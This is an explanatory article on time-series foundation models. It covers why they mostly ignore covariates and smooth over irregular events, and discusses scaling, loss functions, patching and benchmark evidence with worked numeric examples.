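# Cross-series relationships and non-periodic patterns in time-series foundation models

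## Forecasting terms, inputs and scores

Time-series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity measured at regular intervals, such as a region's hourly electricity demand or a shop's daily sales. Traditionally, a forecaster fits a new model to each dataset. A time-series foundation model (TSFM) is a neural network that developers train once on a large, varied collection of series and that users then apply to new series without further training. Most TSFMs take in one series at a time, so they cannot use related data such as weather, prices, promotions or sales at neighbouring shops. They also tend to smooth over movements that do not repeat on a regular cycle. Some newer models accept outside information, which can improve forecasts in some cases but not others.

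### A shop with a promotion and a closure

A hypothetical shop sells about 50 units on an ordinary weekday, 60 on a Friday and 90 on a Saturday. The manager has scheduled a promotion for this Friday and Saturday. Nobody knows yet that a burst pipe will close the shop for six days from the following Tuesday.

Past sales are enough to forecast the weekly cycle, any slow trend and the usual day-to-day scatter. They also include spikes from earlier promotions, so a good model can predict that Friday sales will occasionally reach 95. But unless promotions follow a regular pattern, the date of the next one has to come from the promotion calendar, and the best forecast from sales alone stays near 60 with a wide margin above it. Nothing the shop records gives advance notice of the burst pipe, so any forecast made before that Tuesday will miss the closure, whatever its inputs. Once the shop has shut,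 three days of zero sales are consistent with both reopening tomorrow and closing for good, so a reopening date in the shop's calendar would improve the forecast.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tests Amazon's TSFM of the same name on similar cases from real retail data. From sales alone, the model got the general level right but missed the swings that came with promotions and holidays. When promotion and holiday columns were added, its forecast followed actual sales closely. For a store that closed for an extended period, the sales-only forecast had too wide a range. Adding an "Open" column kept the range narrow during the closure and made the forecast rise at the reopening. These are a few chosen series, so they show that the model can behave this way but not how often it does.

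### Targets and covariates

The target is the series to forecast, here daily sales. A covariate is another series that carries information about the target but that nobody needs to forecast. The most important property of a covariate is when its values become available. A past-only covariate, such as the number of customers through the door, has values only up to the moment of the forecast. A known-future covariate, such as holidays or planned promotions, also has values for the forecast period.

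The same quantity can be a past-only or a known-future covariate. Measured temperature is past-only, but if the user adds a weather service's forecast for next week, temperature becomes a known-future covariate, though with some error. In an electricity-load example from Ansari and colleagues, adding past weather alone reduced the forecast error, and adding weather for the forecast period reduced it further. A test that supplies the weather as later measured, instead of a forecast, gives the model better information than a real user would have.

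Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, a report on a family of TSFMs from The Forecasting Company, write the forecasting task as a single function. Let T be the last observed day and H the number of days to forecast. Then, for each day h from 1 to H,

ŷ(T+h, q) = f( y(1…T), x(1…T), z(1…T+H) )

where y is the target, x the past-only covariates, z the known-future covariates and f the network. The symbol q is a probability level, so that ŷ(T+h, 0.9) is the value that sales on day T+h should fall below with 90% probability. Only z extends past T. Running the network in univariate mode means dropping x and z and forecasting each target from its own history. Multivariate mode keeps the covariates, and y may then also hold several targets at once, such as the sales of twenty branches.

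### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Chronos-2 is a reasonable model to follow through the steps, since its design is close to that of several rivals.

The software first puts every series on a common scale by subtracting the mean of its history and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the shop's sales have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A day with 80 sales becomes 1, and a day with 200 becomes 7. Chronos-2 then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that is nearly linear around zero and grows like a logarithm further out. The two values become 0.88 and 2.64, so the 200-sale day is now three times as far from the mean as the 80-sale day, instead of seven times. This limits the influence of outliers during training.

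The input also has slots for the days ahead. The promotion slots hold planned promotions. Future sales and customer counts are unknown, so the software fills their slots with zeros and adds a marker, called a mask, to distinguish these blanks from real observations.

Next, the software cuts each series into patches, which are blocks of consecutive time steps. Chronos-2 uses patches of 16 steps and t0 uses 32, so two years of daily sales become 46 patches in Chronos-2 and 23 in t0. A small network turns each patch, together with its mask and its position in time, into a vector. The rest of the model processes these vectors as tokens, much as a language model processes pieces of words.

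The core operation is attention, which updates each patch's vector using a weighted average of information from other patches. The weight on patch j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q (here a vector, not a probability) is a learned transformation of the patch being updated, kⱼ is a learned transformation of patch j, and d is the length of these two vectors. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares this with ordinary regression on past values. A regression applies the same coefficient to last week's sales in every window of data, whereas attention recomputes its weights for each window, even though the network's trained parameters stay the same. Attention among the patches of one series is called time attention, and models that use covariates usually add attention among different series.

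After many such layers, a final small network converts the vectors for the future patches into quantile forecasts, and the software reverses the scaling to express them in units sold. Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles for each day, from 0.01 to 0.99. The smaller t0 model, t0-alpha, outputs five, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Zero-shot forecasting means forecasting without changing the network's weights. If promotions double sales in a particular shop, the network has to infer that from the history in its input, which is called in-context learning. Chen and Wang point out that a forecast can be zero-shot in this sense even if the test data were in the pretraining collection, so checking for that overlap is a separate step.

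### Models fitted to one dataset

Older methods estimate their parameters from the user's own data. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing the series with its step-to-step changes to remove trend. ARIMA with regressors adds a coefficient for each covariate, so the effect of the shop's promotions is one explicit number. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, work from a table with one row per day and columns for past sales, day of the week and covariates such as a promotion flag. Meyer and colleagues note that methods of this sort took the top places in the 2020 M5 retail forecasting competition.

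DLinear is a simpler model that splits a series into a trend and a seasonal part, applies one linear map to each and adds the results, using only the series' own history. Chen and Wang write that it matched or beat several elaborate transformers (networks built around attention) on the benchmarks of its day, so attention does not guarantee a better forecast.

A model fitted to a shop's sales learns the effect of a covariate such as promotions directly, but it has very little to learn from if the shop has run only three promotions, and someone has to refit it as conditions change. A time-series foundation model (TSFM) applies patterns learned from millions of other series and needs no fitting, but it can use the promotion calendar only if it is designed to accept covariates.

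### Scores

The standard yardstick is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier: next Friday's sales will equal last Friday's. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average error by the average error that this rule made within the historical data:

MASE = mean |actual − forecast| over the forecast days ÷ mean |yₜ − yₜ₋₇| over the history

The 7 is for a weekly cycle in daily data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaling errors this way because dividing each error by a benchmark method's error gives a quantity with infinite variance.

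Suppose the shop's sales have differed from those of a week earlier by 10 units on average, partly because of past promotions. Here are four days of made-up forecasts, with the promotion on Friday and Saturday.

| | Actual | Seasonal naive | Model with sales only | Model with promotion calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 52 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Thursday | 48 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Friday | 96 | 60 | 64 | 90 |
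| Saturday | 130 | 90 | 94 | 124 |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| MASE | | 2.0 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Skill score | | 0% | 12.5% | 82.5% |

The seasonal naive forecast scores 2.0 because these four days were harder to forecast than the historical average. The skill score compares each model with this baseline on the same days. A model that scores 1.75 has a skill score of 1 − 1.75/2.0 = 12.5%, and one that scores 0.35 has a skill score of 1 − 0.35/2.0 = 82.5%. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) describes skill as the gain over a reference forecast, as a share of the gain a perfect forecast would achieve.

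An average error can hide misses on rare events. If the example ran for thirty days, with an error of one unit on each ordinary day and the same two promotions missed, the sales-only model's MASE would fall from 1.75 to 0.32, which looks like a good forecast. MASE also becomes unstable for series that are mostly zeros, because the historical error in the denominator can approach zero.

To score a whole range of outcomes, forecasters use the quantile loss. For level q it is

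2 × max{ q(actual − forecast), (1 − q)(forecast − actual) }

If the 0.9 quantile for Friday is 80 and the shop sells 96, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 16 = 28.8. If it sells 64, the error is the same size but the loss is only 3.2. Over many days, the forecast that minimizes the average loss is the value that sales exceed a tenth of the time. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages this loss over all levels between 0 and 1, and benchmarks usually approximate it with nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. Lower is better for all of these losses.

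Most of the comparisons between TSFMs come from two public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from many domains and does not test covariates. fev-bench (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates. Several of its creators also built Chronos-2.

Shchur and colleagues calculate a skill score across tasks by taking the geometric mean of a model's error ratios against seasonal naive and subtracting it from one. A model with half the baseline's error on one task and double on another has a skill score of zero. They also report a win rate, the share of task and rival-model pairings in which the model has the lower error, with ties counting as half. Win rates don't reflect the size of the margin, and they depend on which other models are included. Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% on fev-bench in both their results and those of Meyer and colleagues, but its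 win rate is 91.4% in the earlier comparison and 81.2% in the later one, which includes a different set of models.

### Correlation and predictive usefulness

Two series can move together without either helping to forecast the other. For example, two branches of a shop that are both busy on Saturdays have strongly correlated sales, but each branch's own history already contains the weekly cycle. Conversely, a promotion flag that is zero on 350 days of the year may correlate only modestly with sales and still be the most useful input for forecasting the other 15 days.

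The economist Clive Granger's test of predictive usefulness, known as Granger causality, captures the difference. Let F be all the information available before day t, and F⁻ʲ the same information without the history of series j. Series j is of no use for forecasting the average outcome if

E[ yₜ | F ] = E[ yₜ | F⁻ʲ ]

that is, if removing it leaves the expected value of the target unchanged. Despite the name, a series that passes this test need not be a cause. Chen and Wang warn against reading predictive relevance as the effect of an intervention. If the manager has always timed promotions for payday weekends, the promotion flag improves the forecast partly by marking paydays, and the forecast for a promotion in some other week may be far too high. This bears on a further experiment by Ansari and colleagues, who fed Chronos-2 invented promotion schedules and customer counts, saw its sales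 forecasts move in the expected direction, and concluded that it can serve as a simulator for business planning. Plausible movements are weak support for that, since they would also appear if the model had learned only which things tend to happen together.

A practical way to apply Granger's comparison to TSFMs is to run the same network with and without the covariates. When Meyer and colleagues gave t0-alpha data on promotions, holidays and opening days at the Rossmann drugstore chain, its quantile loss on daily sales fell by 43%, so these covariates held usable information. A null result is harder to interpret. On weekly and monthly sales from the M5 competition, prices and calendar events changed the loss by less than 2%. The covariates may add little at that time scale, or the network may have failed to use them.

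## Why pretrained forecasters treat each series alone

Most of the first TSFMs accepted only the target's own history, so nobody could compare their forecasts with and without covariates. Their developers chose this design because a second series often adds little to a forecast, relationships among many series are hard to estimate, and the training collections and benchmarks of the time contained few such relationships.

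### When a second series helps

Suppose a target follows the rule

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + x(t) + e(t+1)

where x is a covariate and e is a disturbance that nobody can see in advance. Both are white noise, meaning that each value is independent of all earlier ones, and both have mean zero and variance 1. A forecaster who sees only the target's history can do no better than predict 0.5 y(t). The error is then x(t) + e(t+1), with variance 2. A forecaster who also sees x(t) adds it to the prediction, and only e(t+1) remains, with variance 1. Knowing x therefore halves the error variance and cuts the root mean squared error from 1.41 to 1, or by 29%. A larger univariate network can't close this gap, because the past values of y contain no trace of x(t).

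In this example, x is a leading indicator, a covariate whose present values reveal later values of the target. It leads by only one step, which matters a lot for longer forecasts. The root mean squared error at each horizon is as follows.

| Steps ahead | Target history only | With x up to the present | With x over the forecast period too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
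| 3 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.15 |

Using x as a past-only covariate reduces the error by 5% two steps ahead and 1% three steps ahead, while using it as a known-future covariate reduces the error by the full 29% at every horizon. The gain also depends on how strongly x affects the target. If its coefficient were 0.3 instead of 1, perfect knowledge of x would cut the one-step error by only 4%.

Now suppose the data are hourly and x is a fixed daily cycle, with the same 24 values every day. The target responds to x as before, but the cycle can now be estimated from the target's own history. For any hour of the day, the past values of y(t+1) − 0.5 y(t) equal x plus noise, so averaging them over 30 days estimates x with an error variance of 1/30. Supplying the true x would then improve the forecast by less than 2%, and this gain approaches zero as the history grows.

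Most real covariates lie between these two cases. Temperature has daily and yearly cycles, and past electricity demand already reflects both. A temperature series mainly adds information about departures from those cycles, such as an early heat wave. A univariate model can therefore forecast demand well for most of the year but poorly on the days when the weather matters most.

### The cost of estimating relationships

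Even when another series carries useful information, a model has to learn how to use it from limited data. The classical tool, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the recent values of all of them. Chen and Wang note in their review that a system of p series with L lags has p²L lag coefficients. With 100 series and 10 lags, that is 100,000 coefficients, compared with 1,000 for 100 separate autoregressions.

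A standard result for least squares gives the error added by estimating extra coefficients. If a regression has k coefficients and n observations, and the predictors are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error on new data is the noise variance multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − k − 1). Each equation of the large system has 1,000 coefficients, so with 2,000 daily observations, about five and a half years of data, the multiplier is 2. That would cancel the benefit of a covariate as good as x in the example above. In a separate autoregression with 10 coefficients, estimation increases the expected squared error by about half a percent. Lagged time series are not independent predictors, so these figures are only a guide, but they give the right order of magnitude.

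Statisticians deal with this by restricting the system. Chen and Wang describe three common ways: penalties that set most coefficients to zero, Bayesian priors that pull coefficients towards chosen values, and factor models that summarize a large panel through a few common components. Each helps only as far as its assumption about the data holds.

Channel independence restricts the model more drastically by forecasting each series in a group only from its own past, with one set of weights shared by all the series. In the linear case above, this leaves 10 coefficients for all 100 series, and all 100 histories supply examples for estimating them.

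In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) tested this strategy with seven forecasting methods, from linear regression to transformers, on nine public datasets. They trained each method once with all channels (the series in a group) as joint input and once channel by channel with shared weights. Training channel by channel reduced the mean absolute error by more than 10% in 92 of 120 comparisons. Average reductions ranged from about 20% for the linear model to 34% for a small feed-forward network.

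Their explanation begins with the linear model. The joint version depends on how each channel correlates with its own past and with every other channel's past, while the channel-independent version depends only on the average of the channels' correlations with their own pasts. These correlations drift between the training and test periods, but drifts in different channels partly cancel in the average. In data on electricity use by 321 clients, the average drifted about 500 times less than the channel that drifted most.

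Han and colleagues then split the error on new data into two parts. One is the lowest error that any model of that type could reach on the test period, which reflects its capacity. The other is the extra error from having learned the coefficients on an earlier period, which reflects its robustness. The joint linear model can always copy the channel-independent solution, so it had the higher capacity on all nine datasets. But its extra error was usually more than ten times that of the channel-independent model, and in most cases this outweighed the advantage. Exceptions included weekly influenza data, where the channel-independent model had about 20% more error than the joint one, and weather data, where it had about 5% more.

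The experiment is weaker evidence against using related series than it appears, because channel independence both removes the other series from the input and pools all channels into one larger training set. The pooling alone could account for much of the improvement. Han and colleagues also made joint models competitive by predicting the change from the last observed value instead of the value itself, and by penalizing large weights. On one dataset of hourly readings from an electrical transformer, this lowered the mean squared error of a joint Transformer model from 0.861 to 0.539 with the best of seven penalty strengths, below the channel-independent version's 0.655. On the electricity data, the joint model's error was still higher, at 0.218 against 0.185. Much of the harm from joint input therefore came from overfitting and shifting levels, which can be addressed without discarding the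 related series.

PatchTST, a transformer from 2023, made channel independence popular. It cuts one series at a time into patches and applies time attention to them. Besides its statistical advantages, this design allows pretraining on datasets with any number of series. Meyer and colleagues note that some earlier networks with covariates fixed the number of inputs before training, so a dataset with one more column required a new model. Reading one series at a time also takes less compute. For 100 series of 23 patches each, time attention compares about 53,000 pairs of patches, whereas attention among all patches of all series compares about 5.3 million.

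*iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) soon took the opposite approach, turning the whole history of each series into a single token and using attention only among different series. Its mean squared error was lower than PatchTST's by 45% on Californian road-sensor data (PEMS), 11% on a second road-traffic dataset and 13% on electricity use. Each of these datasets contains hundreds of similar series. On weather and electrical transformer readings, with 21 and 7 series respectively, the two models' errors were within 1% of each other.

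This pattern fits the idea that related series help when there are many of them and they share disturbances, as neighbouring road sensors do, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that PatchTST did badly on the road sensors partly because patches cope poorly with rapid fluctuations. Both models also saw only the last 96 time steps, and Han and colleagues had found that channel-independent models keep improving with longer histories. Access to other series also doesn't always improve forecasts. Crossformer, another model with attention across series, had a much higher error than PatchTST on the electrical-transformer readings (0.685 against 0.381).

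*VarDrop* (2025) reports that using one token per series became a common design after iTransformer. *Data Augmentation in Time Series Forecasting through Inverted Framework* (2025) notes that attention across series may add noise when the series have no significant correlation, which is the weakness the regression arithmetic predicts. These models were all trained on one dataset at a time. A pretrained network does not have to estimate 100,000 new coefficients for each user, since it applies the same attention weights to any group of series. But it still has to infer from a limited history which other series matter, and it can learn how to do that only from its training data.

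### Training data without drivers

Many target series in public archives lack the variables that drive them, either because nobody recorded those variables or because someone later removed them. In *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled LOTSA, one of the largest such archives, with 27 billion observations. Their tables list past-only covariates for 14 of roughly 100 datasets. Those 14 hold about 5.5% of the observations, almost all of them from the logs of three computing clusters. The tables have no column for known-future covariates.

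Retail datasets show how information about what drives a series can get lost. The M5 competition supplied prices and calendar events along with its sales figures, but LOTSA lists the competition's 30,490 sales series with no past-only covariates. It also lists none for the 111,840 sales series from the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita. For several traffic and transit datasets, Woo and colleagues also dropped each sensor's location, the most direct clue to which series are neighbours.

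The training data for t0-alpha illustrate the situation in 2026. Meyer and colleagues combined real data from GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, a subset of LOTSA, with four synthetic collections. In the GIFT-Eval collection, past-only covariates make up about a sixth of the values, and fewer than one series in ten has more than one target.

| Training collection | Covariates | Series | Target values |
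|---|---|---|---|
| Real data from 89 datasets | Past-only, in some | 2.97 million | 24.9 billion |
| Mixtures of real series | None | 10 million | 21.2 billion |
| Random curves with trends and cycles | None | 10 million | 81.9 billion |
| Simulated networks of causes | Past-only and known-future | 1 million | 22.5 billion |
| Simulated covariate effects | Past-only and known-future | 0.1 million | 0.11 billion |

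Every known-future covariate in this table is synthetic. The two collections that contain them make up less than 5% of the series, so Meyer and colleagues had to oversample them, drawing on them up to 40% of the time in the last phase of training. They also left out two large climate collections because they were too big and too uniform. In LOTSA, the series in those two collections have 45 and 53 targets each, so some of the richest real multivariate data covers only climate.

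Covariates are also harder to pool than targets. A target from any field is a sequence of numbers, and patterns such as a weekly cycle carry over from one field to another. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *UniCA* that covariates are often specific to a task and take many forms, including item identifiers, event types, text and images. A code for store type in one dataset has no meaning in another. Even a numerical covariate can vary in its effect, as when a rise in temperature increases electricity demand in a hot summer but reduces it in winter.

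A network trained on such data can reduce its average error only slightly by learning to use covariates. Suppose one training series in twenty came with a covariate as strong as x in the earlier example, and the others came with none. Using that covariate perfectly would reduce the average error over the collection by about 1.5%. Small improvements in handling trends and cycles, which occur in nearly every series, could easily reduce it more.

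### The first foundation models and their benchmarks

The first TSFMs reflected the data their developers had. Lag-Llama, from 2023, adapted the LLaMA language-model architecture to take earlier values of a series as features, and was trained on fewer than a billion observations from the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting datasets. Google's TimesFM took patches of a series as input and was trained on more than 100 billion observations, mostly Google search trends and Wikipedia page views. Amazon's Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, converted values into a fixed vocabulary and trained language models on the resulting sequences. All three read one series at a time. TimesFM later added support for covariates, but through a separate regression outside the network.

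In a comparison by Woo and colleagues, who built Moirai at Salesforce, only Moirai and TimeGPT-1, a closed commercial model, did not treat each series alone. Moirai placed the patches of all targets and covariates in one long sequence and applied attention across it. Multivariate training examples were hard to find, so where a dataset had only single series, the team combined series from it at random into groups averaging about 37 series. Series from one dataset may share some movements, but this procedure did not ensure that they did. When the series in a group are unrelated, the best forecast of each puts no weight on the others, so many of these examples would have taught the network to ignore other series.

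The published tests of Moirai give little evidence of whether its multivariate design worked. When Woo and colleagues replaced its attention scheme with a simpler way of labelling the series, the normalized error on the Monash benchmark rose from 0.655 to 0.904. But all the Monash datasets in their tables have one target and no covariates, so the difference cannot come from information in related series. In a separate test on long forecasts, the team tuned the choice between joint and separate forecasting for the smaller datasets, so a good score there could have come from running Moirai in univariate mode.

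Salesforce's original Moirai supported multivariate forecasting and covariates, but in November 2025 Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) dropped both from *Moirai 2.0*, "seeing minimal benefit" in them. They think this was probably due to a shortage of good multivariate data, and they leave open a return to covariates with the help of synthetic series. *Moirai 2.0* keeps the patches and the transformer, but it replaces the encoder with a decoder that predicts the next patches from earlier ones. It also uses one patch size instead of several and forecasts quantiles instead of a mixture of probability distributions.

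The new model outperformed the old one on GIFT-Eval with about a thirtieth of the parameters of the largest original. This does not show that covariates were useless, because the paper traces the improvement through seven successive versions, and none of these steps adds or removes covariates as a separate change. The largest gain came from switching to quantile loss, which reduced the normalized MASE from 0.85 to 0.744. The paper gives no figure for the "minimal benefit". Versions with 87 million and 305 million parameters did slightly worse than the one with 11 million, which supports the idea that data were the bottleneck.

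The choice of benchmark also favoured univariate models. GIFT-Eval, which does not test covariates, became the standard test for TSFMs, and Meyer and colleagues ran even t0 on it in univariate mode. A multivariate network needs more computation and training data, and a team that tunes its design on such a benchmark sees almost none of the benefit. fev-bench has tasks with covariates, but Meyer and colleagues observe that univariate models such as TiRex still rank near its top. They suggest that either accuracy on the target's own history matters most or the benchmark does not isolate the use of covariates well enough.

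### Three explanations for a missing gain

A covariate may fail to improve a TSFM's forecast because the data lacks the relevant information, because the architecture can't use it, or because the model never learned to use it during training. Each problem needs a different fix, and the example with x and y shows how to tell them apart.

No model can gain from a covariate x that adds no information about y beyond y's own history, as when x is a fixed daily cycle and the history of y is long. One way to check is to fit a model, such as a regression or gradient-boosted trees, to the dataset with and without x. A clear gain from including x shows that the information exists. The lack of a gain is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the dataset may be too small for any fitted model to measure the effect.

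If the architecture is the cause, the covariate cannot affect the forecast. Moirai 2.0 never uses x in its calculation, so its root mean squared error on the original example would be at least 1.41 however long it trained. Fixing this requires a different network or an added module. *An Empirical Evaluation of Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Isiacik, Le Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. The foundation models tested mostly process channels separately, and they became less effective as the dependence between channels grew, while specialized methods did better on complex datasets. The task was classification, however, and forecasting may differ.

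If training is at fault, the architecture can pass information from x to the forecast, but the trained weights use it poorly, so the error could stay near 1.41 even when the network receives x. One can test this by retraining the same architecture on data in which covariates do drive the targets and checking whether the error on new examples falls towards 1.

The original Moirai could take covariates as input, so the lack of such an input cannot explain why its developers saw only a small benefit from them. Plausible causes include training on randomly joined series and testing on data where covariates add little. Fitting a model to the M5 sales with and without prices and calendar events would help explain why those covariates barely changed t0-alpha's loss.

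## Why irregular changes are smoothed away

A TSFM given only the target's history cannot predict when an unannounced promotion will happen, so some smoothing is the best available forecast. But several common design choices also favour repeating past patterns over predicting changes, even when the history contains signs of the change.

### Scaling and growth

Suppose a series doubles every 10 steps and reaches 1,024 at step 100, the end of its history. The mean of the history is about 153 and the standard deviation about 240. Chronos-2 standardizes each series and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine (arcsinh), with these results:

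| Step | Value | Standardized | After arcsinh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| 80 | 256 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 512 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| 100 (last observed) | 1,024 | 3.63 | 2.00 |
| 130 (to forecast) | 8,192 | 33.5 | 4.20 |

With standardization alone, the network would have to output 33.5 after a history in which nothing exceeded 3.63. Arcsinh reduces that target to 4.20 and makes the growth easier to continue, because each further doubling adds about 0.7. Extending a straight line through the last ten steps of the transformed series gives a forecast of about 10,200 at step 130, compared with only 2,560 when the line is fitted to the same steps in the original units.

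However, the compression also reduces the penalty for missing the growth. Chronos-2 computes its training loss on the transformed values, where a forecast that stays at 1,024 is off by 2.2 instead of 29.9. A forecast of 3,100, well under half the true value, is off by only 1.0. In principle, this doesn't change the ideal quantile forecast, because arcsinh preserves order and its quantiles convert back exactly. But in practice, training mostly reduces the errors that add the most to the loss, and arcsinh makes errors on extreme values add less.

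Models also differ in whether they compute the loss before or after converting forecasts back to the original units. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) shows that converting first multiplies a series' influence on training by bᵖ, where b is the number that the scaling divided by, usually the standard deviation, and p is 1 for quantile loss and 2 for squared error. A shop whose sales vary by 200 units would then count ten times as much under quantile loss as one whose sales vary by 20, and a hundred times as much under squared error. Slow-selling items, whose sales are often sparse, would have very little influence.

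Stepka and colleagues could determine how 21 TSFMs compute the loss. Of these, 14 first convert the forecasts back to the original scale, though in some of them the form of the loss cancels the effect of the conversion. When the researchers pretrained models with four architectures, computing the loss on standardized values instead lowered the MASE in all 24 comparisons, with an average reduction of 18.8% on GIFT-Eval.

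Some models update the mean and standard deviation as they move along the series, so that training never uses future values. This can erase a trend. If a series rises in a straight line, its latest value soon settles at about 1.73 standard deviations above the running mean, whatever the slope, so the scaled series becomes flat. *Tiny-TSM* (2025) deals with this by giving the network the drift in the mean and standard deviation as extra inputs. *Toto 2.0* (2026), which describes a TSFM for computer-monitoring data, combines running statistics with arcsinh.

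In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer with several kinds of scaling. Combining running statistics with arcsinh gave the best forecasts from histories longer than 128 steps. But arcsinh made forecasts worse when the mean and standard deviation came only from the first eight patches, possibly because later values can then lie far from the initial level, where converting back from arcsinh turns small errors into large ones.

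Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found that Chronos-2 underestimated exponential growth. When they trained it further on exponential series, its error measures improved by more than 50%. The scaling was the same throughout, so it doesn't make growth impossible to forecast, and the original pretraining must account for much of the problem.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested whether the internal vectors of nine TSFMs contain information about properties such as trend slope and oscillation frequency. They fitted linear formulas to estimate each property from these vectors. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the estimates correlated with the true value at least 95% as well as those of a reference method given the form of the process. The researchers then changed one property of a synthetic history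 and compared the change in the forecast with the change it should have produced. The median response was only 0.46 of the expected size, and in three models a change in slope moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The information was therefore still present after scaling, but it only partly affected the forecast.

### Why the median misses rare events

Suppose an event of size 10 occurs on 30% of days, the other days are zero, and nothing in the history indicates which days will have events. A forecast of m, between 0 and 10, has an expected absolute error of

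0.7m + 0.3(10 − m) = 3 + 0.4m

This is smallest at m = 0, the median, so the best forecast by absolute error never contains an event. Squared error favours the mean instead. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, split the mean of a non-negative series into two factors:

E[y | x] = P(y > 0 | x) × E[y | y > 0, x]

where x is the history. The first factor is the probability of an event and the second is its expected size, so the mean here is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the probability rises from 1% to 49%, the mean rises from 0.1 to 4.9 while the median stays at zero. Seven of the 12 TSFMs in their study use the median as their point forecast.

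The other quantiles contain more information. At an event probability of 30%, the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles are both 10. At 5%, the nine usual quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, are all zero, and only a model with more extreme quantiles, such as Chronos-2 with its 0.99 quantile, can represent the risk. Averaging the quantiles keeps some of this information in a single number, and Schoess and von Wangenheim found that for most models that forecast the median, this average ranked likely event days better than the median did.

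Forecasts that are accurate for each day can together describe a future that cannot happen. If a delivery of size 10 is certain to arrive on one of the next ten days, each equally likely, the daily median is 0 throughout, which leaves out the delivery. The daily mean is 1, which spreads the delivery evenly over the ten days. Quantiles for separate days cannot express that exactly one delivery will arrive. That requires a set of simulated futures, each covering all ten days with the delivery on one of them.

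Unlike most TSFMs, the original Chronos is trained with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models, to predict a probability for each value in its fixed vocabulary. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tested it on a series that switches at random between 0 and 1. Chronos forecast values near 0 or 1. TimesFM, trained on squared error, moved towards the mean of 0.5. Chronos-Bolt, a later version of Chronos trained on quantile loss, moved towards the median, which for this series can be any value from 0 to 1.

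When 0 and 1 are equally likely, a forecast of either value looks more realistic than their mean but isn't more accurate. The expected absolute error is 0.5 for any forecast from 0 to 1, while the expected squared error is 0.5 for a forecast of 0 or 1 and 0.25 for the mean. On a smooth wave with random spikes, Chronos sometimes forecast spikes that did not occur. Comparing Chronos with Chronos-Bolt doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Chronos-Bolt also replaced the fixed vocabulary in the input.

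### Patches and frequencies

Any patch is a sum of waves, from a constant level to a wave that alternates at every step. A slow cycle is almost entirely low-frequency. A one-day spike in a 16-step patch spreads its energy (the sum of its squared values) evenly over all frequencies, so only a sixteenth of it is in the constant level. A network that favours low frequencies will therefore tend to smooth away the spike while preserving the cycle.

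Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about the small network that turns each patch into a vector. If a group of patches contains only ω different frequencies, and the network's weights meet certain size conditions, the patches' vectors lie close to a space whose dimension is at most proportional to ω. If instead n patches come from n separate frequency bands and the weights are random, the vectors very probably spread over a number of dimensions proportional to n. Slow and fast movements therefore enter the transformer in nearly separate directions, and later layers can give one much more weight than the other.

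The preference for low frequencies is an experimental finding. The theorem does not determine which frequencies the network will favour, and its second part describes random weights, not trained ones. Yu and colleagues trained versions of Chronos-Bolt with patches of 1 and 16 steps and tested them on the sum of a slow and a fast wave. The version with 16-step patches largely missed the fast wave. They attribute this to training data in which slow movements contain most of the structure and fast ones are mostly noise.

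The same preference helps when fast movements are noise. On a slow wave with random noise added, the 16-step version recovered the wave better. In a test that varied the number of outliers in a wave, the 1-step version was more accurate when there were none, and the 16-step version handled them better as their number grew. A network often can't distinguish a promotion from a recording error using sales data alone, so filtering out one tends to remove the other. Adding a promotion flag to the input would let the network tell them apart.

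Patching can also distort regular cycles. With daily data and 16-step patches, Saturdays fall in different positions from one patch to the next, and the arrangement repeats only every 112 days. Networks that process the whole history in both directions, as Chronos-2 does, generally preserve cycles better, but this can be a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues constructed a series that alternates between steady and growing oscillations. Chronos-Bolt followed the steady parts and forecast badly, while TimesFM did better. Shorter patches are one response to the loss of detail. *Toto 2.0* reduced its patches from 64 to 32 steps, which doubles the number of tokens and increases the computation needed for attention.

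### Copying from the history

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a simple forecasting method based on what the original Chronos often does with chaotic series. The method finds the earlier stretch of the series that most closely matches the last D values, then copies the values that followed it, repeating them if the forecast needs more. With a shop's daily sales and D = 7, the best match will usually be an earlier seven-day stretch that ended on the same weekday, so the method continues the weekly cycle without anyone specifying its length.

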